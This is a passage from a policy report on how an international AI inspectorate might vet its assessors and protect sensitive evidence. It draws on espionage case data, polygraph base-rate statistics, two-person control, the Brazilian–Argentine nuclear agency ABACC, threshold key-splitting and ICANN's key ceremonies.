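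The article also suggests that the government keep counterintelligence information to itself and give companies only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but a rejected researcher could not answer an accusation she had never heard, which was one of the faults the court found in Hinton's case. The AI inspectorate could appoint an independent reviewer to read the secret reasons and tell the applicant as much as was safe. A state unwilling to show the reviewer its reasons could still use one of its limited refusals.

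### Four ways to vet the 60 assessors

Home states could vet the assessors, as NATO's members do, or the inspectorate could vet them itself. The inspectorate could also pay a third state, such as Switzerland, to vet everyone. The remaining option is a joint board that examines the inspectorate's files before anyone is hired and lets A and B each object to a candidate.

| | Home states | Inspectorate | Third state | Joint board |
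|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Records** | Fullest, but a state will hide its own agents | Good on public records and whatever applicants agree to share | Poor for people who have never lived there | The inspectorate's records, plus what A and B know |
| **Bias** | Towards people loyal to the home state | Towards backgrounds that the investigators understand | Towards the third state's friends | Against anyone close to A or B |
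| **Privacy** | The home state learns more about its citizens | One employer learns a great deal | A foreign government learns a great deal | Two rival governments may learn a great deal |
| **Time** | A month to half a year in Britain, unknown in many other states | About a year to vet the first 60 | Probably slow for people with no local records | The inspectorate's time, plus any disputes |
| **If a rival wants the files** | It must steal from up to 22 governments | One theft exposes everyone | One theft exposes everyone | It has already seen whatever the board saw |

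A third state such as Switzerland has the advantage of police, databases and experienced investigators, but it would know little about most applicants, because few would have lived there for close to the five or ten years that Britain expects.

It is also hard to be sure that a third state's intelligence service is neutral. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the foreign involvement since 1993.

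The joint board is the only arrangement that makes direct use of what each rival knows about the other's agents. But unlimited objections would make the posts hard to fill. Suppose A and B each object to 30 per cent of candidates. If they choose independently, 49 per cent remain, and the inspectorate needs about 123 candidates to fill 60 posts. If they never object to the same person, which is more likely when each objects to people friendly with the other, only 40 per cent remain and it needs 150. The remaining candidates would mostly have few ties to either country, so they would tend to have less experience of advanced AI.

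The files could also endanger applicants, since they contain information a blackmailer could use. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records covering 21.5 million people. An applicant from B who tells the inspectorate that she once gave money to a banned opposition group could go to prison if B's government saw her file. She would be safer not mentioning it, but investigators who later found out would conclude that she had lied.

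It would probably be best for the inspectorate to vet the 60 itself and give A and B a limited right to object. Home states would supply police certificates and confirm dates and degrees. A and B would see a one-page summary of each candidate's nationality, education, employers and funding, most of which they would learn anyway when the inspectorate told them whom it had hired. They would have 30 days to object, and this would replace the later chance to refuse the same person without giving a reason. An intelligence warning without evidence would lead investigators to look further, but would not by itself disqualify anyone.

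Only the investigators would hold details of candidates' debts, relationships and political history. Once they had settled a question about income, for example, they could record "no unexplained income" and destroy the bank statements. If they investigated two candidates for each post, half of the 120 files would be on unsuccessful candidates, and the inspectorate should delete those as soon as the appeal period ended.

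## How well vetting predicts espionage and leaks

Vetting the 60 assessors would take six investigators about a year and put private details about some 120 candidates in the inspectorate's files. This is worthwhile only if it keeps out people who would spy or leak, or does some other good. Governments have vetted their officials for decades, but there is little public evidence of how well it works.

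### The 209 cases

Much of the public data on American spies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radio specialist who had spied for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed the center's database of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Herbig relied mainly on public sources such as newspapers, biographies and court papers. The database includes people who were not convicted of espionage because they defected, died or struck a plea bargain first, if the evidence against them was clear.

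Of the 209 people Herbig studied, 186 committed at least some classic espionage, meaning they passed protected national security information to a foreign government. The other 23 leaked secrets, broke export controls, stole trade secrets or worked as undeclared foreign agents. Herbig sorted all 209 by the date they started.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
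| Held a clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Held no clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 | 62 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Recruited by someone else | 33 | 27 | 27 | 87 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Main motive: loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Main motive: resentment, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Main motive: coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
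| Other main motives | 6 | 9 | 8 | 23 |

Nine people's clearances are unknown, as is how two people started spying. Herbig's team had to infer motives, often from what spies said after their arrest, when they had reason to make themselves look good.

Of the 62 people without clearances, 21 had an accomplice with access and ten relied on secrets they remembered from when they were cleared. Gwendolyn Myers worked in a Washington bank. Her husband brought notes home from the State Department, and she typed them up for Cuban intelligence. If the AI inspectorate vetted only its assessors, it would learn little about the people they live with.

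Most of the 209 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends and relatives recruited the other 30. More than half of those who started after 1989 were at least 40 when they did. Investigating such people when they were first hired might have found nothing, because they had not yet done anything wrong.

A few spies were close to being placed agents. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she later worked for several US government agencies. She recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and spied for 17 years.

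### What a list of spies cannot show

Two-thirds of the people in the database held clearances, but that figure isn't vetting's failure rate. Some of them were honest when their government vetted them. Like the known cases at international organisations, the database also omits the spies whom vetting stopped and those whom nobody has caught. There could be many uncaught spies, since 56 of the known ones spied for at least five years. To work out an error rate, researchers would need to know how many spies and how many honest people went through vetting, and how many of each passed.

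Warning signs raise the same difficulty. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 68 of the 209, or 33 per cent. Debt trouble helps identify spies only if it is more common among them than among honest officials. If, for example, 15 per cent of honest officials have debt trouble and one official in 1,000 is a spy, an official with debt trouble is about twice as likely as average to be a spy, but the chance is still only about 1 in 450. A government that refused everyone with debt trouble would turn away about 450 honest people for each spy it stopped, and would still let in about two-thirds of the spies.

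Vetting also affects who ends up in the database. Only five people among them spied mainly because somebody coerced them, and all five started before 1980. This may mean that blackmail is rare, or that vetting has kept out the people who were easiest to blackmail. Blackmail could be more common at an international body, because home states can have leverage over assessors.

### Why rare spies are hard to find

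A check's usefulness depends on three numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of spies it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of honest people it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of spies among the people checked.

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges from them whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used it to screen staff at its laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which 10,000 employees, including ten spies, take the test. Examiners can set either a lenient threshold or a strict one, under which even a mildly suspicious reading counts as a failure.

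| | Spies | Honest employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict threshold: fail** | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| **Strict threshold: pass** | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| **Lenient threshold: fail** | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| **Lenient threshold: pass** | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

The strict threshold catches eight of the ten spies, but only about one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. The lenient threshold raises that share to about one in 20, but eight spies pass and keep their jobs.

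The same test would look impressive in a criminal investigation where 5,000 of 10,000 suspects were guilty. At least 83 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, because there would be far more guilty people to find, even though the test would be no more accurate. The National Research Council calculated that the proportion of spies among those tested affects the number of false alarms per spy much more than the test's threshold or accuracy does. It also pointed out that the figures apply to any check of similar accuracy, which would include a background investigation.

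The example assumes a 90 per cent chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. The council's committee thought real screening was almost certainly less accurate than this. The 57 studies it drew on all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. An examiner who asks "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a much easier job than one who asks whether someone has ever disclosed a secret. Spies may also learn to beat the test. Cuba gave Velazquez and Montes practice polygraphs as part of their training.

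Doctors use inaccurate screening tests too, but they can usually follow a worrying result with a better test. The committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph. If agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation.

Real vetting systems seem to use lenient thresholds. Gonzales's (2026) review of Daniel Lomas's *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present* gives British figures. In 1967 officials checked 233,000 names against police and security service records, usually without the person's knowledge. They rejected 2,373 serving officials and 3,790 applicants, or 2.6 per cent of the total. In 2001 Britain's Defence Vetting Agency rejected 0.2 per cent. The strict polygraph in the American example failed 16 per cent and the lenient one 0.4 per cent. Unless British investigators were much more accurate than that polygraph, a system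 that rejected so few people would have missed most of the spies who applied. Some of the worst candidates may have withdrawn or never applied, so the rejection rate doesn't show the full effect of vetting.

### Are the usual criteria any good?

The usual criteria for a clearance include debt and unexplained wealth, and Herbig's figures give some support to both. Besides the 68 people with debt trouble, 44 showed signs of unexplained wealth while they were spying. About a tenth had marital problems beforehand, and a tenth had started an affair. These figures are incomplete and include no comparison with honest officials. Unexplained wealth is also of little use in hiring, because it appears only after a spy has been paid.

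Vetting criteria can reflect prejudice as much as evidence. After two British diplomats defected to the Soviet Union in 1951, Britain introduced more thorough checks that treated homosexuality, debt and heavy drinking as character defects. Gonzales also describes a Foreign Office memo whose author thought an applicant with a Chinese surname would be "susceptible to Chinese influence".

Vetting criteria that seem sensible may still predict future behavior poorly. The National Research Council found no explicit theory, let alone good evidence, linking criteria such as past drug use to later disclosure of secrets.

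Psychological tests also have limited power to predict which insiders will do harm. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed published research for the Defense Department and interviewed nine experts. They found solid evidence that some traits, including narcissism, low empathy and a tendency towards anger and resentment, are related to deliberate attacks by insiders. But much of the research consists of case studies in which psychologists assessed people after they had done harm. Only a small minority of people with these traits ever do harm, and applicants have good reason to hide them.

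Baweja and colleagues concluded that testing every applicant would be premature and recommended starting with the riskiest posts, which in the AI inspectorate would be the 26 assessors in the strictest grade. All nine experts favoured testing more people, though not everyone. A bad result should lead to an interview with a psychologist, because an engineer can be blunt and resentful without being a security risk.

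### Checks that never stop

In the past decade the United States has moved from reinvestigating people every few years to continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for changes. This should help identify people who get into trouble after they are hired. *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats* (Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues, 2019), a RAND Corporation report, identifies potential gains in speed and cost. However, most results were not public, and there was little baseline data on how ordinary employees behave.

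The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, says the council overseeing the reform had reported by early 2025 that all national security personnel were enrolled in continuous vetting. Enrolment does not show whether the checks find spies. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, a news report on a later GAO survey of 45 agencies and 626 contractors, reports that most agencies thought continuous vetting had reduced risk, saved money or helped in some other way. But the agencies were judging their own programmes, and less time spent on paperwork would have counted as a benefit.

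Better evidence would have to come from agencies' records, but GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found significant problems with the reliability of clearance data. The audit covered seven agencies with more than 90 per cent of the people in the federal clearance system, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site. GAO judged that 86 per cent of the agencies' statistics on continuous vetting were inaccurate or incomplete, as were 42 per cent of those on clearance decisions. These percentages measure flaws in the statistics rather than in the checks themselves, but Congress can't use such statistics to find out how many checks were right.

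Good vetting also achieves nothing if nobody acts on the results. In September 2026 an inspector general reported that dozens of US immigration employees had stayed in sensitive posts despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security replied that it was "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees had held national security positions for years "without appropriate vetting".

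### Spies, leakers and careless people

A check that finds people who might sell secrets may be useless for finding people who would give them away on principle. Seven people in Herbig's database leaked information. One was Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI linguist with American and Israeli citizenship. In 2009 he gave a blogger about 200 pages of transcripts of conversations that the FBI had recorded inside the Israeli embassy. He leaked them because he feared an Israeli attack on Iran and objected to Israel's lobbying in Washington, motives that a search of his bank statements would not have revealed. A vetting officer might have worried instead that he would help Israel.

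Seven cases are too few to show what a typical leaker is like, and leakers who are identified may differ from those who are not. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the US Justice Department. The department opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but none of the referrals led to an indictment.

The National Research Council thought that disclosing secrets to unauthorised people, including what it called "pillow talk", was probably far more common than espionage. That would make a check for disclosures more informative than a check for spies. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees had disclosed something, and the strict polygraph were equally accurate for disclosures, more than a third of those who failed would be guilty, compared with about one in 200 in the search for spies. However, many of the guilty would have told a spouse something trivial, and an inspectorate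 that dismissed them all might lose some of its best people.

Assessors can also expose evidence through carelessness, such as leaving a laptop on a train, without being angry, indebted or disloyal. Luckey and colleagues treat negligence and intent as separate kinds of threat, and Baweja and colleagues focused on deliberate harm, so the traits they discuss may not help to identify careless people. A record of small security breaches would probably be a better guide, but a new recruit from a university may never have worked anywhere that kept one.

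### Three agents among 60 assessors

Suppose that three of the people chosen for the AI inspectorate's 60 posts are placed agents, and that vetting is as accurate as the strict polygraph in the American example. It then has an 80 per cent chance of catching each agent and wrongly rejects 16 per cent of honest people. The base rate is 5 per cent, 50 times higher than in the American example, which should make the task easier.

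Vetting would reject about nine of the 57 honest people and, on average, 2.4 of the three agents, so about one in five of those rejected would be an agent. If each agent's chance of being caught is independent of whether the others are caught, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The inspectorate would also have to fill the vacancies. If the new candidates included the same share of agents and went through the same checks, that chance would rise to about 56 per cent.

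An 80 per cent detection rate is optimistic, because a state can give its agent a clean record, as the KGB did at the UN. The table varies the detection rate and keeps the false alarm rate at 16 per cent. Its figures apply before the inspectorate fills any vacancies, and the last column is for a team of six drawn by lot from those who pass.

| Chance of catching each agent | Agents left, on average | Chance that at least one is left | Chance that a team of six includes one |
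|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.15 | 14% | 2% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 49% | 7% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 88% | 17% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 99% | 26% |
| 5% | 2.85 | Almost 100% | 31% |
| No vetting | 3 | 100% | 28% |

If vetting rejects 80 per cent of agents, it cuts the risk to a file handled by six people by three-quarters, but there is still about an even chance that an agent remains somewhere in the inspectorate. If it rejects 20 per cent, the risk to the file barely changes. If it rejects only 5 per cent, the risk rises slightly, because investigators reject a larger share of honest people, who have ordinary debts and complicated travel, than of agents, who have carefully prepared records.

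The three agents may also resemble one another. If one state placed all three using the same cover story, investigators might catch all of them or none. The chance that any agent remains would then be only 20 per cent, but if one remained, all three would.

At the rates in the polygraph example, a lenient threshold would probably reject none of the 57 honest candidates, but it would have only a 20 per cent chance of catching each agent. A stricter threshold would deprive a small organisation of scarce specialists. Even if it wrongly rejected 16 per cent of honest candidates, the inspectorate would lose on average one of its seven eligible attack specialists.

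### What vetting can still do

Vetting may discourage some people from applying or from misbehaving later. The National Research Council found no direct scientific evidence that polygraph tests do this, but indirect evidence suggests that any check has some deterrent effect if people believe that it works and that getting caught has serious consequences. The Council also found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they think is real. Deterrence would work best on people considering spying or leaking on their own initiative. A placed agent applies on instructions from an intelligence service, which may consider the risk worth taking.

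There is better evidence that vetting can exclude obvious risks. Chinese intelligence officers paid an American, Glenn Shriver, $70,000 and encouraged him to apply for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. In his CIA application he lied about his foreign contacts, a trip to China and the money. The authorities arrested him in June 2010, before he had seen any secrets. Herbig thinks the CIA had probably recognized his deception before his interviews and polygraph test. The inspectorate's investigators could check a candidate's old passports for undisclosed trips, but would probably need a government's help to discover secret payments.

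Denying someone a clearance does little good if he can still handle the documents. In 1985 Randy Jeffries worked as a messenger for a company in Washington that transcribed secret testimony to Congress. He had no clearance, having lost a job at the FBI and spent several years in drug rehabilitation. The company had him tear up classified pages by hand, and he took a stack of them home to sell to the Soviet Union.

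Vetting can also uncover problems that an employer could help with. For 16 of the 209 people, a sudden financial crisis seems to have triggered the espionage. An inspectorate that knew about an assessor's debts could offer a loan, or keep the assessor off the most valuable files until the debts were paid. Herbig's data do not show whether such help would have stopped any of the 16. People will also hide their debts if they expect to lose their jobs over them.

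Finally, vetting may reassure governments enough to hand over their evidence. The inspectorate could not work without that confidence, but the National Research Council warned that too much faith in a check can lead officials to relax other precautions. Suppose the inspectorate's director trusted the 80 per cent vetting so much that he let 20 assessors read a file that only six needed to see. The chance that at least one reader was an agent would rise from 7 to 23 per cent, nearly as high as the 28 per cent for six unvetted readers.

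## Mixed-nationality teams and shared control of access

Even fairly good vetting could leave an agent among the 60 assessors. The AI inspectorate should therefore organise its work so that one disloyal person can do little alone. It can make people work in pairs and lock stored evidence so that nobody can open it unless several others agree.

### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, nobody handles sensitive material alone. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *two-person control* as requiring at least two authorised people to watch the material at all times, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. An engineer and a guard would not be enough, because the guard could not tell a routine command from one that copies a model's weights.

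Organisations have often adopted the two-person rule after a betrayal. The US Navy introduced it for encryption keys after John Walker sold some to the Soviet Union, according to *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013). The US National Security Agency began applying it to system administrators in 2013, after one of them, Edward Snowden, gave journalists a large collection of its documents. An administrator could then move key information only with a colleague present. The change took time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to convert.

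The rule works better for physical objects than for computer files. Two people can easily see whether a key has left a safe, but one of them could copy a file with a single command while the other looks away. A commenter on Schneier's post added that people who sit together for hours come to trust each other and stop checking. US security guidance, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, suggests rotating duties to make collusion harder. With four attack specialists, the inspectorate could form six different pairs and change them every day.

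According to the guidance, waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency. Starting a test of a dangerous model should take two people, but either of them should be able to stop it alone.

Schneier writes in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs. The inspectorate has few specialists and only 30 days, so it should require two people only when someone could copy, alter or delete evidence.

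If each assessor independently has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is 0.25 per cent. This calculation doesn't hold if one government placed both of them, which is a good reason to pair people from different countries.

### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

The Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) balances Brazilian and Argentine staff at every level. The two countries created it in 1991 to check that neither was diverting nuclear material to weapons. The table shows its staffing in 2024, from ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

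| | People | Balance between the countries |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, which governs the agency | 4 | Two from each country |
| Secretariat, which runs it | 12 officers | Six from each country, and the top two swap jobs every year |
| Inspectors | 100 | 53 Brazilians, who inspect Argentina, and 47 Argentines, who inspect Brazil |

The inspectors have ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry and work for ABACC only when it calls them, as it did with 55 of the 100 in 2024. An inspection goes as follows:

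1. The governments suggest inspectors, the Commission approves a list, and the Secretariat chooses from it.
2. The inspectors go to ABACC for a briefing and collect their equipment and seals.
3. At the plant, with the operator present, they compare the records with the nuclear material, take measurements and samples, and check the seals and cameras.
4. They write a report with their own conclusions and hand back the equipment.
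5. ABACC's permanent staff evaluate the results again. If they cannot resolve a discrepancy, the Secretariat may report it to the Commission as an anomaly.

The second evaluation matters because the inspectors soon return to their regular jobs. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the inspectors' reports therefore have to be detailed enough for others to follow up.

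In the early years, ABACC's inspection teams usually had two members, according to Marzo in *Afternoon Session*, a talk from the mid-1990s. One was an expert in nuclear accounting, and the other knew how that type of plant worked and could spot a suspicious change in the equipment that the accounting expert might miss. Both came from the same country. The teams are therefore not mixed, but a mixed-nationality staff chooses them and checks their work.

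Marzo, a Brazilian who was then one of ABACC's two planning officers and was its Secretary by 2024, described how the agency kept surprise inspections secret from its own staff. His Argentine counterpart would tell him only that an inspection would take place at a Brazilian enrichment plant within the next four weeks, and he learned nothing more until it was over. The operator could delay the inspectors for at most two hours. The AI inspectorate could adopt the same secrecy by keeping officers from B out of the planning for any visit to a data centre in B.

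ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections by 2024, according to Gonzalez and colleagues. That year it made 112 inspections and 61 visits to check plant designs, and found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement. It made another 119 inspections in 2025. This record does not show how well the system would detect cheating, since neither country is known to have tried to cheat under it.

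Some evidence suggests that ABACC can deal with obstruction. Marzo recalled a plant operator who refused to give inspectors some information. ABACC told its four commissioners, one of them told his foreign minister, and the minister told the president, who ordered the operator to co-operate. The inspectors had the information within a week. An AI inspectorate with a 30-day deadline would need to move as fast, which would be hard for 22 governments, two of them hostile to each other.

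*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes Brazil and Argentina as "rivals rather than mortal enemies". Two of ABACC's directors told Dunlap that its founding depended on compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspections. The confidence began among nuclear engineers and spread to politicians. One director thought that parts of the system might work in the Middle East, but the other doubted that it could take hold outside South America. AI researchers in the United States and China have some contact with each other, but there is much less political and military confidence between the two countries.

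The IAEA inspects the same plants alongside ABACC and reaches its own conclusions, so other countries do not have to rely on ABACC alone. Two governments that inspected only each other could agree to overlook each other's violations. The twenty other members of the AI inspectorate would worry about the same kind of collusion if they left the work to A and B.

### When to pair rivals

Pairing an engineer from state A with one from state B would help keep both honest, because each would be eager to report the other for trying to copy a file. Loyalty to a home state is a danger in most of the inspectorate's work, but here it would make people more watchful. Marzo said that ABACC's inspectors took pride in representing their countries and knew that it would be very bad for their own country if the other secretly built a bomb.

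Pairing rivals makes secret copying harder, but both members of a pair see whatever is on the screen. If they test B's model together, A's engineer learns how it behaves, and if they read the informant's reports together, B's engineer may work out who the informant is.

Inspectors can sometimes avoid seeing secret information by measuring something less revealing. In 2004 Brazil would not let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant, but would let inspectors test the uranium going in and coming out. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil said that its machines were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design. Iran Watch's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* suggests instead that Brazil was hiding where the centrifuges had come from. Testing only the uranium would have protected either secret.

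The AI inspectorate should pair people from A and B only for the fingerprint check and other tasks that reveal equally little, such as sealing a server or watching a technician destroy a disk. For reading attack programs, it should pair people from two other members that are not close allies. They would have less reason to watch each other than rivals would, but what they learned would not go directly to A or B.

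### Splitting a key among several people

Pairs protect evidence while people are using it, but an administrator could still copy it from storage. Under threshold access, stored material can be opened only when a set number of the key-holders act together. The inspectorate would encrypt the file and split the decryption key among them.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A computer chooses a curve that has the value 7 when *x* is 0, such as *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*², picking the other two coefficients (here 2 and 1) at random. It gives each holder one point on the curve and then deletes the curve.

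| Holder (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (*y*) | 10 | 15 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of the points, so any three holders can find its value at 0, which is the key. For the first three holders, this is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. The first two cannot work out the key by themselves, because it depends on the third share. A third share of 22 gives a key of 7, but 23 would give 8 and 24 would give 9. Real systems use keys nearly 80 digits long and arithmetic based on remainders, so that two shares leave every possible key equally likely.

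When three holders combine their shares of the decryption key, the whole key exists on one computer, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it. The holders should therefore enter their shares into a tamper-resistant device that decrypts the file without displaying the key.

### The internet's key ceremonies

A similar arrangement already protects part of the internet. The domain name system turns a web address into the number of the computer that holds the site. Digital signatures show that nobody has altered that number, and they all depend on one root key. Someone who stole that key could help send people to fake sites without their noticing. ICANN, the California non-profit that manages the key, invites independent experts from around the world to help control it at ceremonies about four times a year, according to ICANN's *Inside the Room*.

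The root key stays inside tamper-resistant devices at two American sites. Each site has seven outside experts called crypto officers, and at least three must attend to switch a device on. Seven other people hold shares of a key that unlocks an encrypted backup, and any five of those shares are enough.

The first group of trusted community representatives came from many countries, including rivals. The DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *ICANN names trusted community representatives* (2010) lists a Russian among the officers for the western site and a Chinese expert among the holders of backup shares. Two of the seven officers at the eastern site and one at the western site were American, so no country had three officers at either site. Keeping that balance takes effort because suitable people are unevenly spread. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists twelve backup representatives,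 five of them under the United States and three under the Netherlands.

Anyone can check what happens at a key signing ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) covers the one held near Los Angeles on 12 August 2026 and provides the script, footage from three cameras, the computers' logs and a certificate for the destruction of two old devices. External auditors also attend, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

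Even so, the ceremonies rarely go exactly to plan. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a crypto officer reports serving for two years before attending a ceremony with no departures from the script. The AI inspectorate should expect and record small departures without treating each one as a sign of sabotage.

ICANN's task in its ceremonies is easier than the inspectorate's would be. ICANN can broadcast everything except the key itself, whereas the inspectorate could film the key-holders but not the evidence. ICANN also schedules its ceremonies far ahead, and even then travel plans can fall through, as when the pandemic forced it to allow only remote attendance. An inspectorate with 30 days would need most of its key-holders to live near its headquarters.

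Foreign key-holders also can't stop the host state from seizing the building. The inspectorate should therefore keep its devices in a country that neither A nor B controls.

### A lock with five keys

Suppose that the inspectorate uses a three-of-five lock and that each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least three are disloyal is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

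or about 0.12 per cent. A single holder would be disloyal 5 per cent of the time, about 43 times as often.

Requiring more keys would make theft even rarer but also make the lock harder to open. The last column of the table assumes that each key holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of being ill, out of reach or unwilling.

| Keys needed | Enough holders are disloyal to open it | Refusals that block it | Too few holders are available |
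|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost 0% | 1 | 41% |

These figures are badly wrong if one state directs several holders. Suppose three of the five come from one bloc of allied states, with a 5 per cent chance that the bloc orders them to open a file and they obey. The risk is then 5 per cent again, and the other two holders add no protection. If the bloc has only two holders, it also needs one of the remaining three. If each of those three has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal and willing to help, the total risk is about 0.7 per cent, which is six times the figure for independent holders but still much lower than 5 per cent.

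No bloc should therefore hold more than two keys. In a three-of-five lock, this limit also prevents a bloc from denying access by itself, since that takes three people too. But if A's bloc and B's bloc each had two keys, the fifth holder would decide every dispute, and both intelligence services would try hard to recruit that person. Giving each bloc one key and the other three to people from three unaligned states would spread that pressure among more people.

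Three holders who refused to act could still keep a file shut until the deadline passed. The inspectorate could ask holders to check only that a request names the right case and readers, and to give written reasons if they refuse. If the holders blocked A's own evidence, A could supply another copy for five different holders to lock, but B might not do the same for logs collected from it.

The key-holders need no expertise in AI and never have to read the files, so the inspectorate could choose them from its analysts and administrators, or from small states that cannot supply a specialist. A disloyal key-holder who has never seen a file also cannot reveal its contents.

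### What readers remember

Once four attack specialists have read a program, any of them could describe it from memory to a government years later, even if the files are locked away. The inspectorate can only try to keep what each person learns to a minimum.

A supervised reading room prevents some copying. Baker and colleagues sketch one for employees of an AI company who are checking what their employer has told inspectors. The company loads its claims onto a personal computer, and an employee reads them while one company representative and one inspector stay in the room. Because neither can see the screen, the inspectors do not learn the company's secrets, and the company can't see what the employee is looking at, which makes the employee harder to intimidate.

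In this design, the readers already know the secrets. An engineer in B who wrote the training code could confirm that the company had declared the right version without revealing any secrets to a foreigner. But she might lie out of loyalty, or because she expects B's police to question her. The AI inspectorate would still need its own assessors to read some material. Using the same room, with no phones allowed and all notes kept inside, would prevent them from taking photographs or copies, but they could still memorise a two-page training method.

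Dividing the evidence among specialists can limit how much any one of them could memorise and leak. Suppose an attack program first gets into a power company's network and then disables the equipment, and each of four specialists independently has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal. If all four read the whole program, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is about 19 per cent. If two read only the first half and the other two only the second, the whole program can leak only if each pair includes a disloyal reader, and the chance of that is about 1 per cent. However, half a program may still be dangerous, and neither pair would notice if the two halves did not work together.

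A computer could run the whole program against the mock grid and report only whether the power went off. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that people remember what they see, while engineers can write code that keeps and sends only the required answer. Both sides can inspect all of the code before it runs. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that each side can keep its own data secret, as AVERI and Google did in their pilot. If an evaluator hides its questions, a developer can't train its model to answer them.

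Harack thinks existing hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but he shares the UN Scientific Advisory Board's doubts about state-level attackers. For the most sensitive secrets, he suggests that a company record fingerprints of its data and computations as it works. The company would later take the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Computers there would check the data against the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the results. A centre this secure would take years of research and engineering.

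Answers can also leak secrets if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility from about a million, so the parties should agree on the number of questions as well as the code. People would still have to decide whether the questions were the right ones, and specialists would have to read the decisive steps of the model's attack on the mock grid.

### Letting the inspected state check the inspectors

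These measures would reassure B only if it could see that they worked. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that an inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Under this principle, which he calls "filterability", evidence about compliance should be separable from everything else inspectors might learn, and the state should have records it can audit.

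Daley is writing about a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, but his reasoning applies to other inspections. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can make this worse, because a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments.

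He traces part of the problem to politics. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientists' calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed inspections most.

In the power-grid case, B could keep a duplicate of every file assessors took from its company. It could also receive a log of who opened each one, and send an engineer to watch the inspectorate delete its copies. A should have the same rights over the informant's reports. But if the log showed assessors going straight to one building's records, B might infer where the informant worked. The inspectorate should therefore withhold the log until the case is over, and perhaps remove some entries even then. An independent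 auditor could confirm to B that the missing entries contained no evidence of theft.

Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and calls it conjecture that monitoring of advanced computing can be made filterable against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited tasks, but these are far from a full inspection system. Filterability is also harder to achieve with people than with machines, because B could confirm that no file had left the building but couldn't audit an assessor's memory.

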